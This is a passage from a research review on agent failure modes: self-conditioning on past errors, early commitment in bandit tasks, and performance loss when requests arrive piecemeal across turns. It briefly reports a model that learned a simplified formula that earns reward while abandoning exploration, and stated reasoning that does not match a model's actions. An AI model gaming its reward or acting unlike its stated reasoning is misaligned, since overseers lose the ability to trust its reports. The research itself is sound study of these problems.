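Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no sign of failure. This reproduced 83% of the effect, so most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the record. The models were mainly copying that text, and a clearer error message would do little to stop them. Larger models may copy less, since this part of the effect shrank as model size increased, even within the narrow range of sizes Gumaan tested.

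### Checking, voting and reasoning

On the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues tried several remedies that required no new training. One was to tell the model to check its previous total before each answer and recalculate the sum if necessary. In the early turns, this helped Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step, but the extra text soon filled the context window and accuracy collapsed. It barely helped Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

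Majority voting was no better, improving accuracy only slightly. The experimenters sampled many answers from Gemma3 at each turn and kept the most common one, using about as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would. Voting removes errors that vary between samples, but it can't remove an error that the record of earlier turns makes likely in every sample.

Qwen3's thinking mode did remove self-conditioning. In this mode the model reasons at length before each answer, and the software deletes that reasoning from the record before the next turn. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do more within one turn. When the experimenters supplied many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six without reasoning, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 handled over 100 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. (Qwen3-Next, which replaces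 part of standard attention, beat larger models that use only standard attention.)

Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why Qwen3 didn't show self-conditioning when it reasoned. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train it to reason, which might make a model aim for success instead of merely continuing the text. Deleting old reasoning from the record could also weaken the influence of earlier turns. Gemma3 still showed self-conditioning when prompted to reason step by step, but comparing it with Qwen3 can't separate these explanations, because the two setups differed in the model, its training and the contents of the record. The experimenters had to keep Gemma3's old reasoning in the record because it stopped reasoning when they removed it.

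Comparing Qwen3 with thinking on and off doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because both modes use the same weights. The training did not prevent self-conditioning when reasoning was off. It may have taught the model to reason in a way that protects against self-conditioning, but the extra computation from reasoning could also be enough. A better test would give reinforcement learning to only one of two copies of a model, then let both reason with the same rule for deleting old reasoning.

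Later work makes the deletion of old reasoning a less likely explanation. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a set of files, some of them locked. The software repeatedly reported that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so the model had to work this out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule against touching locked files. With reasoning, the rate was about 2%, and it hardly mattered whether the old reasoning stayed in the record. In episodes twice as long, keeping the old reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. The benefit came mainly from reasoning at the moment of the decision. However, the experiment did not inject errors into the record, so it doesn't directly test self-conditioning.

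### Trimming and cleaning the history

A sliding context window, which shows the model only its most recent turns, also reduced self-conditioning. When Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma3 12B, smaller windows allowed longer runs because the model saw fewer old errors to imitate. This method suits the running-sum task unusually well, because the model needs only the dictionary, the latest total and the next word. An agent booking a trip may need a date that the user mentioned fifty turns ago, which a short window would leave out.

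Old material in the record can help or harm. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes mathematics conversations in which a detail that the model invented early led to a wrong answer several turns later. Deleting the model's past responses would remove that detail. But *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) finds that keeping old reasoning improves the scores of small Qwen3 models by about 3–5% on a test of tool use over several turns. A fixed rule about how much to delete can't separate useful details from harmful ones, which is one reason to train agents to manage their own memory.

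Deleting only the errors can fail too. Gumaan found that removing a failed call and trying again made exact repetition 2.6 times as common. Deleting the call restored the prompt that had produced it, so a model that always picks the most likely output would make the same call again. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help either. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, because the model still had information about the failure but no longer had the exact text to copy.

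A clean record is especially risky when the error has already changed something outside the conversation. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents filling in a plan, such as a week of meals and venues. They stopped each agent after it had saved a wrong entry and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. The wrong entry stayed in the plan, and only the record changed:

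| What the new agent saw | Share of the next unfinished entries it got right |
|---|---|
| The original record, with the error | 50% |
| A record falsely showing that the agent had saved the correct entry | 44% |
| The original record and a neutral note | 51% |
| The original record and a note identifying the error and giving the correct entry | 66% |

Both the false record and the helpful note contained the correct entry, so seeing the answer can't explain the difference. A new agent that read the false record had little reason to fix the plan. But the false record also lowered accuracy on other entries, which Pakhomov and colleagues cannot explain. The note came in a message from the user, which may have led the agents to give it more weight. Most runs reached the 24-step limit, although the gap was already present after six steps.

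These results suggest it is better for a harness to correct the outside world as well as the record or, if that isn't possible, to tell the agent plainly what is still wrong. However, writing the helpful note required the right answer, which a harness usually lacks.

### Signs of the effect in realistic tasks

The running-sum task has one correct answer per turn, but a realistic agent can often choose among several reasonable actions. To look for self-conditioning in such settings, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks and searched for cases in which an agent kept repeating its earlier mistakes or building on them. They estimate that such cases make up roughly 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world), 33% on WebShop (shopping on a simulated website) and 20% on GAIA (questions that require research and tools). In one WebShop failure,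 the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

These figures show that repeated mistakes are common in failed runs, but not that earlier errors caused later ones. An agent might keep rewording a search because it has no better idea. Nobody altered the records to test whether the earlier errors were the cause. Sinha and colleagues also acknowledge that whether a step was correct is often a matter of judgement.

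Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the error behind the failure typically entered about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. A language model annotated the runs, so the percentages may be imprecise. This suggests that many early errors do damage because agents leave them uncorrected, even if the rate of new errors stays the same.

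Some evidence suggests, however, that recovering from one error helps an agent recover from later ones. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Perhaps the agents imitate the successful correction in their record. But some types of error are easier to fix than others, and agents would tend to recover from those both times even if they had learned nothing from the first.

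### Training against the effect

Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models, not inherent properties of transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models), and say that fine-tuning on the task might change the results. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a failed attempt to train models to correct their own mistakes. The experimenters inserted artificial errors into worked arithmetic problems, each followed by a sentence recognising the mistake and a corrected step. The trained models still did not correct their own errors, which differed from the artificial ones.

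*Reflective Recovery* (2026) therefore starts from errors that the model made itself. Let $x$ be a problem, $w$ the model's partial solution including its error, and $c_1, \dots, c_m$ the tokens of a continuation that corrects it. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(c_i \mid x, w, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to a token. The model reads the error, but the sum covers only the correction, so the training never rewards writing the error. *SWE-Lego* (2026) applies the same principle to software agents. Failed tool calls stay in the training examples but don't count towards the loss, which improved performance by over 2 points.

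*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested whether such gains come merely from more practice at the task. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen3.5 model on 8,577 examples of recovery from errors already present when the agent took over, and another copy on the same number of tokens from successful runs of the same workflows. Training on recovery brought much larger gains, so practice alone can't account for them. If the successful runs contained few mistakes, the second copy would have had little chance to learn what to do after one.

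Another option is to have a stronger model help while the agent makes its own attempts. In *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model supplies the right action at the point of a serious mistake, then a recovery action at each of the next few turns. A few turns of guidance were often enough to rescue an attempt. Reinforcement learning can also improve recovery. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), the agent's next action corrected 41.4% of failed calls after this training, up from 27.2% before.

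That last comparison gave both models identical records containing an error, so it comes close to an altered-history experiment. But it measured whether the model fixed a particular failed call, while self-conditioning concerns the accuracy of later steps in general. An agent could learn to fix failed calls and still become less accurate elsewhere when its record is full of mistakes. Researchers could test this by varying the share of errors in the record, before and after training, and checking whether accuracy at turn 100 still falls.

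## Settling too early on one option

An agent can fail by settling on one option before it knows how good the others are, even if none of its steps looks wrong. For example, a coding agent asked to speed up a slow program might find a change that helps a little and spend the rest of its time refining it, although another approach would have made the program ten times as fast. Researchers study this failure in bandit problems, which are simple enough that they can calculate exactly how much the agent lost. Training has brought small models close to the best classical algorithms on these problems, but in one study training also made a model more likely to permanently abandon the best option.

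### Regret and the UCB rule

A multi-armed bandit works like a row of slot machines. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Each arm has a fixed average reward that the agent doesn't know, and pulling one arm gives no information about the others. The agent therefore has to split its rounds between exploration (trying arms to learn about them) and exploitation (pulling the arm with the highest average reward so far), which is all a greedy agent does.

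Regret is the reward an agent loses by not pulling the best arm every time. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the regret over $T$ rounds breaks down by arm as

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{a} \Delta_a N_T(a)$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the gap between the best arm's average reward and arm $a$'s, and $N_T(a)$ is the number of times the agent pulled arm $a$. Suppose the best of five arms pays 1 in 60% of pulls and the other four pay 1 in 40%. Each pull of a wrong arm then costs 0.2 on average. Over 100 rounds, an agent that picks at random has an expected regret of 16, and one that settles on a wrong arm from the start has a regret of 20.

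The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule is a standard way to keep regret low. It gives each arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest:

$$\text{score}_t(a) = \hat{\mu}_t(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_t(a)$ is the average reward from arm $a$ so far, and the second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks each time the agent pulls the arm and grows slowly while the agent pulls others. The constant $C$ sets how much the agent explores.

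*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of the history its agents receive, with 20 pulls of five arms. The last two columns below show the UCB rule applied to this history.

| Arm | Pulls | Average reward | Score at C = 0.5 | Score at C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.249 | 0.62 | **3.21** |
| 1 | 2 | 0.281 | 0.89 | 2.73 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.790 | 1.12 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.279 | 0.78 | 2.28 |
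| 4 | 7 | 1.015 | **1.34** | 2.32 |

Arm 4's bonus at $C = 0.5$, for example, is $0.5\sqrt{\ln 20 / 7} \approx 0.33$, which brings its score to about 1.34. At this setting, UCB makes the same choice as a greedy agent. At $C = 2$, it picks arm 0, which has the worst average, because a single pull is weak evidence. If rewards vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, an arm as good as arm 4 would give a reward as low as −0.249 about one time in ten. Whether another pull of arm 0 is worthwhile depends on how many rounds are left to use what the agent learns from it.

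### The one prompt that worked

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without any training for the task. Their main problem was the one above, with one arm that gives a reward 60% of the time and four that do so 40% of the time. They varied the story, the hints, the form of the history and the answer, and whether the model reasoned first. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when given a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a harness-calculated summary of each arm's pulls and average reward.

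Most of the other combinations settled too early. Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured this by counting suffix failures. A run has a suffix failure at round $t$ if the agent never pulls the best arm from round $t$ to the end. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best arm early in more than 60% of 20 runs, each 500 rounds long. More rounds would probably not have helped, since an agent gets no new evidence about an arm it never pulls. Two other GPT-4 prompts avoided suffix failures only by pulling all the arms about equally often to the end, so the model never used the results of its earlier pulls.

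Reward figures alone would not have revealed these failures. In a follow-up with 200 rounds, the successful prompt earned a median reward of 0.54 (where 1 is the average for always pulling the best arm) and had suffix failures at the halfway point in 3% of runs. The same prompt with a raw history instead of a summary earned 0.65, with suffix failures in 12% of runs. A purely greedy algorithm earned 0.60 and failed in 47%. Failures in fewer than half of the runs barely affect the median, and 200 rounds may be too few for exploration to gain more reward than it loses.

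Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could explore if it had the right prompt and the harness summarised the history for it. They also concluded that a more complex task may have no such simple summary, and suggested that fine-tuning might be necessary in such cases.

### Greediness, frequency bias and the knowing-doing gap

Later work examined this failure more closely, then tried to correct it through training. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The agent chose among coloured buttons for 50 rounds, with the raw history in its prompt.

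The most widespread failure was greediness. Schmied and colleagues measured it by action coverage, the share of arms the agent tried at least once. With ten arms, the 2B model covered 40% and the two larger models covered 65%. They had nearly all stopped trying new arms after about ten of the 50 rounds. Without reasoning, all three sizes covered only about 25%. With 20 arms, even the largest models reached only 45%.

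Model size had more effect on frequency bias, the tendency to pick whichever arm appears most often in the history, even if its reward is low. To test for it, the experimenters wrote histories of random choices and then repeated the last choice up to 100 times. The 2B model picked the most frequent arm 96% of the time and became more certain as repetitions increased. The 27B model picked it only 14% of the time, but mostly chose greedily instead. This fits Gumaan's finding that very small models tend to copy a tool call that has just failed, and that larger models do this less.

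The knowing-doing gap is a mismatch between what a model works out and what it does. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27B model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right arm. They then checked whether the model pulled that arm (the optimal action) or the best-scoring arm among those it had tried (the greedy action). By these definitions, the optimal and greedy actions can differ only while some arm is untried.

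| | Greedy action | Optimal action | Other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect reasoning | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper gives two figures for how often correct reasoning led to a greedy action, 58% and 64%. The table explains the difference. The 58.1% is a share of all actions, whereas $58.1 / 90.3 \approx 64\%$ is the share among cases with correct reasoning. Only about 24% of the cases with correct reasoning led to the optimal action. (The top row adds up to 90.3%, so the 87% that the text reports for correct reasoning seems slightly too low.)

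The model was following a long and unusual instruction, and its written calculation may not have driven its choice. If it didn't, people who rely on an agent's stated reasoning to predict what it will do would still have a problem.

### What reinforcement learning reduced and what it left

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning on their own reasoning and choices. Let $c$ be the prompt, $z$ the model's response (its reasoning and the arm it picks), and $\rho = \pi_\theta(z \mid c) / \pi_{\text{old}}(z \mid c)$ the ratio of the response's probability under the current model to its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises the average of

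$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The advantage $A$ measures how much better the agent did from that round onwards than a baseline predicts. Since it includes later rewards, a pull with a low reward that reveals a good arm can still have a positive advantage. The clipping limits how far one update can move the model, and the last term penalises drift away from the starting model. The reward came from the bandit itself, with a penalty of 5 for a response that named no valid arm.

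Regret fell for both models on bandits they had not seen in training. The 2B model's coverage of ten arms dropped at first but had risen by 12 percentage points after 30,000 updates. Frequency bias also weakened. When a choice appeared up to ten times in a row, the share of answers that copied it fell from 70% to 35%, but copying stayed common after many repetitions. Schmied and colleagues also conclude that the knowing-doing gap narrowed, but the detailed breakdown above is for the 27B model, which did not receive this training.

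The trained 2B model still tried only about 50% of the arms. Adding a reward of 1 for each new arm it tried raised this to 70% and lowered its regret further. So the original reward was part of the problem, and rewarding exploration directly worked better.

Longer reasoning also helped: doubling the limit from 256 to 512 tokens per response during training brought the 2B model to about the level of the trained 9B model. Without reasoning, the trained 2B model barely matched the untuned 2B model with reasoning.

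Changing the harness to make the agent try every arm once at the start produced large gains without any training. The agent chose well afterwards, so the models could evidently use information about the arms but didn't tend to gather it on their own. This fix requires a short, complete list of options, which an agent working on an open-ended problem doesn't have.

### Imitating an optimal algorithm

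Because UCB already explores well, a model can also learn by copying it. In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict UCB's choices in recorded bandit runs. They compared each model and method with all the others on 16 bandits. The win rate is the share of these comparisons in which a given model or method earned significantly more reward, so it depends partly on which others were included. Flash's win rate was 27.7% with a raw history and no training, and 65.6% after fine-tuning. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 60.0% with its best prompt and no examples, and UCB reached 90.6%.

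Training on easy problems improved Flash's performance on harder ones. After training on easy bandits with five arms, it won 48.4% of comparisons on hard bandits with 20 arms, while the untuned model won 34.0%. The untuned model had the advantage of a summarised history, so the gap probably doesn't exaggerate the benefit of training.

Nie and colleagues also changed the harness so that the prompt gave each arm's average reward and UCB bonus. The model only had to add the two numbers for each arm and pick the arm with the largest sum. On bandits with yes-or-no rewards, untuned Flash still chose the best arm in only 16.8% of 1,000 rounds, compared with 65.0% for UCB.

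The same help was much more useful in a film recommendation task, where the best choice depends on the user. It raised Flash's win rate from zero to 46.4%. Fine-tuning on examples that included the help brought the rate to 89.3%, compared with 28.6% for fine-tuning on the raw history alone. A version of UCB designed for such tasks scored 96.4%.

Schmied and colleagues got a similar result with imitation. After supervised fine-tuning on 32,000 UCB runs, the 2B model had about the same regret as UCB, which their reinforcement learning did not achieve. One likely reason is that UCB's runs contain plenty of exploration, while a greedy model learning from its own attempts seldom explores.

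### Lower regret, more abandoned arms

Chen and colleagues compared imitation and reinforcement learning more systematically, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. For imitation, they fine-tuned the models on about 32,000 worked examples that calculate the UCB scores and pick the highest. For reinforcement learning, they tried three rewards. One was the bandit's own noisy reward. Another was based on the true averages of the arms, which the experimenters know during training:

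$$\tilde{r}_t = \frac{\mu_{a_t} - \mu_{\min}}{\mu^* - \mu_{\min}}$$

This reward is 1 for pulling the best arm and 0 for pulling the worst, so it doesn't depend on luck. The last option gives a reward of 1 when the model picks the same arm as UCB with $C = 0.5$, and 0 otherwise.

All four methods brought the 7B model close to UCB's performance. The reinforcement learning episodes and the games that supplied the imitation examples were 50 rounds long, but the gains lasted in tests of 300 rounds. They also mostly carried over to bandits with ten arms and to a different type of reward. The table shows 64 test runs of 300 rounds each. Thompson sampling, another classical algorithm, randomly draws a plausible average reward for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw.

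| Agent | Average reward | Rounds on the best arm | Greedy choices | Runs that never pulled the best arm after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Untuned 7B model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| RL, bandit's own reward | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
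| RL, reward from true averages | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| RL, reward for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |

Every trained version earned far more than the untuned model, but each abandoned the best arm in some runs, which the untuned model never did. The 9.4% failure rate comes from six of 64 runs. If two agents were equally prone to this failure, a split of six to none would occur only about 3% of the time. The 4.7% rate comes from three runs, so that difference from the untuned model could easily be chance.

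The first two rows show that average reward can hide the problem. The greedy algorithm and Thompson sampling earned almost the same reward, although the greedy algorithm abandoned the best arm in a quarter of its runs and Thompson sampling never did. A greedy agent wastes few pulls when its early estimates are right, and over 300 rounds the reward it gains this way can offset what it loses in the runs where it fails.

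Short runs can make a hasty agent look better than a careful one. A careful agent might lose 10 to exploration in every 300-round run. A hasty agent might lose only 3 in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth settle on an arm that is worse by 0.2 per round and lose 60. The hasty agent's average regret is 8.7, which is lower than the careful agent's. If the runs were ten times as long, the bad run would lose 600 and the hasty agent's average would exceed 60, while the careful agent's regret would grow only slowly. A high suffix failure rate signals this problem without longer runs. *DORA Explorer* (2026), a more recent paper on exploration without training, reports this rate alongside regret.

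Counting suffix failures doesn't measure how much reward a failure loses. Every wrong arm is equally bad in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' problem, but in Chen and colleagues', the second-best arm may be nearly as good as the best, in which case abandoning the best one hardly matters. The model trained to match UCB had the most suffix failures of the trained versions, but it also chose the best arm most often. It would suit someone who cares about typical results over a few hundred rounds better than someone who can't tolerate an occasional bad run.

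### How a student of UCB became greedy

The model that earned rewards for matching UCB usually explained its choices with a slightly different formula. In 98% of its responses, it gave the bonus as

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N_t(a)+1)}{N_t(a)}}$$

This bonus depends only on how often the agent has pulled arm $a$, not on the total number of rounds. In the 20-pull history above, arm 0 has one pull and an average of −0.249. With $C = 0.5$, the learned formula gives it a score of about 0.17, which stays the same until the agent pulls the arm again, whereas under the real UCB rule the score keeps rising. If arm 4 kept its average of 1.015, UCB would pull arm 0 again after roughly 900 rounds. This is well past the end of a 300-round test, which helps explain why UCB also had some suffix failures.

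Chen and colleagues trace the change to the reward. UCB makes greedy choices more often as its uncertainty shrinks, and at $C = 0.5$ it already made them in 83% of the first 50 rounds. A student can therefore earn most of the reward by picking the arm with the best average and ignoring the rest of the rule. Early in training, the model wrote the correct formula but often got the logarithms and square roots wrong, so the training may have penalised the formula for arithmetic mistakes.

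Models trained with supervised fine-tuning followed UCB more closely but were fragile in another way. A model trained only on rewards of 0 and 1 made errors in simple sums when rewards were negative. In one such environment, 78% of its choices were not the arm it had calculated to have the highest score, so the training had produced a new knowing-doing gap. A model trained on rewards that could be negative did not have this problem in any of the environments tested.

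### Why training can push in either direction

Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a model explore more, while Chen and colleagues found that it made one explore less. The starting models probably account for much of the difference. Before training, Gemma 2 2B tried too few arms. The untuned Qwen 7B model kept pulling poor arms instead of settling too early. It made greedy choices in under half of the first 50 rounds, so it had no suffix failures but earned little.

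The untuned 3B version of Qwen began much greedier and abandoned the best arm in 12.5% of runs. Reinforcement learning with the reward based on true averages lowered this to 1.6%. The reward for matching UCB raised it to 17.2%, although that version earned more on average. So training increased early abandonment in the 7B model, but its effect on the 3B model depended on the reward.

An experiment with much smaller models supports this account. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained models from scratch on 9 million simple games. In one kind of game, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes jams, and occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If the lock changes in 5% of games, the better choice is to try the key again after one failure and switch to the hammer after two. Reinforcement learning made the models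 more decisive in both cases. The probability they gave the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two.

This worked only if the model already tried the hammer often enough. When the original games contained a switch in 1 of 232 such decisions or fewer, none of 90 training runs learned to switch, and the model tried the hammer even less often. The algorithm was a form of GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A run had a 50% chance of learning to switch when about 35 groups were expected to contain a successful switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had seemed impossible to learn.

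### From bandits to tools

A bandit problem leaves out much of what makes exploration hard for an agent with tools. The arms are listed, each pull returns a number, and the agent can freely return to any arm. A coding agent has to think of the alternatives itself, may get only an error message back, and changes the files whenever it tries something. It may also have time for only three or four approaches, in which case it makes sense to be fairly greedy. Long-run regret matters more for a system that makes the same choice thousands of times, such as one that recommends films.

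Real tools also have meaningful names. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that informative labels on the arms made language models explore less. This helped when the labels matched the rewards and did serious harm when they didn't. An agent may therefore settle on a tool called "fast_search" before it has any evidence about the tool, and tests with arbitrary button colours would not reveal this.

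Early commitment does show up in richer tasks. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents that could delegate work to either of two peers mostly settled on one within a few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. *OdysseyArena* (2026) reports limited exploration in 38 of the 47 failed attempts it examined by Gemini 3 Pro Preview at long interactive tasks. Because the analysis covered only failures and tested no changes, it can't show how many of the attempts would have succeeded with more exploration.

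JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, tested whether agents do better when their queries are split among separate runs and the best result is kept. One task was to find the highest reward in a branching tree, where some branches start well but lead nowhere. With 48 queries in a single run and minimal reasoning, GPT-5 reached 63% of the maximum on average, while a simple algorithm reached 96%. Splitting the 48 queries among four runs raised GPT-5's result to 94%. A single run could have made all the same queries, so splitting them can't help an ideal agent. It helps an agent that commits early because the agent gets four chances to commit to something good. The same split helped much less when GPT-5 searched for the peak of a hidden curve, raising its result from 72% to 75%.

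None of the training studies tested whether a model that had learned to explore in bandits also explored more when it used tools. The closest test was tic-tac-toe, but Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B model separately for that game. Its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 is a loss. It still needed a list of the legal moves in its prompt to play well.

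## Answering before the request is complete

Users of real systems often reveal what they want bit by bit, unlike in a bandit problem, where the agent knows its task from the start. A model can therefore commit to an answer before it has the details. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave models the same requests either all at once or one detail at a time. Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when the details came gradually. Training has since removed much of this loss in small models, though mostly on mathematics problems.

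### Cutting a request into shards

The requests came from existing benchmarks and covered six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries, tool calls, answers to mathematics problems, table captions and summaries. A language model split each request into shards, short statements that each add one piece of information, and reworded them as remarks a user might make. The first shard always gives the goal, and the others must make sense in any order. Laban and colleagues kept a request only if models given all its shards in one message reached at least 80% of their score on the original wording. They then checked and edited the shards by hand.

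One mathematics problem has these six shards:

1. The user wants the total calories in Andrew's pastries.
2. There are 200 mini cinnamon rolls.
3. There are also 300 mini blueberry muffins.
4. A mini pastry has about a third of the calories of a normal one.
5. A normal cinnamon roll has about 600 calories.
6. A normal blueberry muffin has about 450.

The correct answer is $200 \times 200 + 300 \times 150 = 85{,}000$. Llama 3.1 8B responded to the first shard by inventing four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant, and estimating the calories in each. It kept adjusting these inventions as later shards supplied the real facts. Its final answer, 45,000, counted only the muffins.

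GPT-4o-mini played the user. It revealed at most one shard per turn and picked one that suited the model's last response, so a model that asked a sensible question usually got the information it needed. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out. Only the best answer counted, so models had several chances instead of the one they would have had with a single message.

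The two controls gave the model everything in a single message, either as the original request or as a bulleted list of all the shards. Models scored 95.1% as well on the list as on the original, so most of the 39% drop must come from spreading the information over several turns rather than from rewording or lost details.

### How much the models lost

The table shows average scores out of 100 with the original request and with one shard per turn. The last column gives the average relative loss over all six tasks, or five for OLMo 2, whose context window was too small for the summary task.

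| Model | Python | Database queries | Tool calls | Mathematics | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 19 → 14 | 55 → 22 | 56 → 14 | 80 → 46 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 → 22 | 64 → 26 | 83 → 46 | 64 → 37 | 38% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74 → 46 | 93 → 27 | 98 → 70 | 96 → 67 | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 88 → 61 | 94 → 42 | 96 → 65 | 94 → 68 | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97 → 73 | 93 → 46 | 95 → 63 | 92 → 71 | 38% |
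| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78 → 66 | 94 → 35 | 95 → 33 | 85 → 70 | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 → 68 | 97 → 44 | 98 → 36 | 90 → 64 | 36% |
| o3 | 86 → 53 | 92 → 35 | 90 → 60 | 82 → 63 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99 → 71 | 92 → 32 | 97 → 48 | 96 → 67 | 39% |

Strong models lost about as large a share of their score as weak ones. Losses also varied widely between tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept most of its Python score but lost almost two-thirds of its tool-call score.

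The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, although reasoning had kept Qwen3's earlier errors from leading to new ones in the running-sum task. Responses from o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were about a third longer, and Laban and colleagues suspect that longer responses add more assumptions to the conversation.

Some multi-turn tasks cause no such loss. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, they did about as well as with the whole text. Each new pair of sentences needed only its own translation, whereas a new shard usually changes the entire answer. In *SCB* (2026), a later test of speech models, four commercial systems scored between 5 and 25 percentage points lower with one shard per turn than with all the shards at once.

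### Less able or less consistent?

Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times per condition and split the loss into two parts. If $S$ is the set of scores for one request, its aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ are

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude is roughly a model's score in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. When models received one shard per turn, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models become much less reliable but only slightly less able.

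This split is less informative than it looks, because on four of the six tasks a run scores either 0 or 100. Suppose a model succeeds in all ten runs with the full request and in three with shards. Its average falls by 70 points, but its aptitude, the 90th percentile score, stays at 100, so the whole loss counts as unreliability even though the model now usually fails. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) used the same two measures on question answering with partial credit. Without documents, models got worse fairly evenly across runs. With retrieved documents, the loss was concentrated in the bad runs, but unreliability rose by only 5 to 8 points.

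Still, the high aptitude, like a high pass@k, means that models succeed at least occasionally on many tasks. This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, which needs some successful attempts to reinforce.

### Early answers stay in the record

In the Python and mathematics tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first answered in the opening fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first answered in the last fifth. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of waiting, because a conversation ends as soon as an answer is correct. If the total counts only turns that took place, a correct first answer always falls in the last fifth.

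Better evidence comes from adding a final message telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong and listing every shard. This raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 when the same kind of list was the only message. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining 14-point gap probably comes from the earlier conversation. In the experiments with altered records, too, a model's old mistakes affected its new answers.

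Simpler changes to the harness helped less. Repeating all the earlier shards in every message raised GPT-4o's average to 65.3. Telling the model that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask about them, raised the average by only about one point. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in a model's output, still left a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs. These results are a reason to try training models, either on the conversations or to keep a written memory of what the user has said.

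### Three rewards

*RLAAR* is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers and justified abstention. Li (2025), in *Verifiable Accuracy and Abstention Rewards in Curriculum RL to Alleviate Lost-in-Conversation*, had models go through whole conversations during training, so that each response became part of the record for the next turn. In 10% of the conversations, the software withheld some shards. The reward for the last response was

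$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model has every shard and answers correctly} \\ 1 & \text{if shards are missing and it writes "Abstain"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

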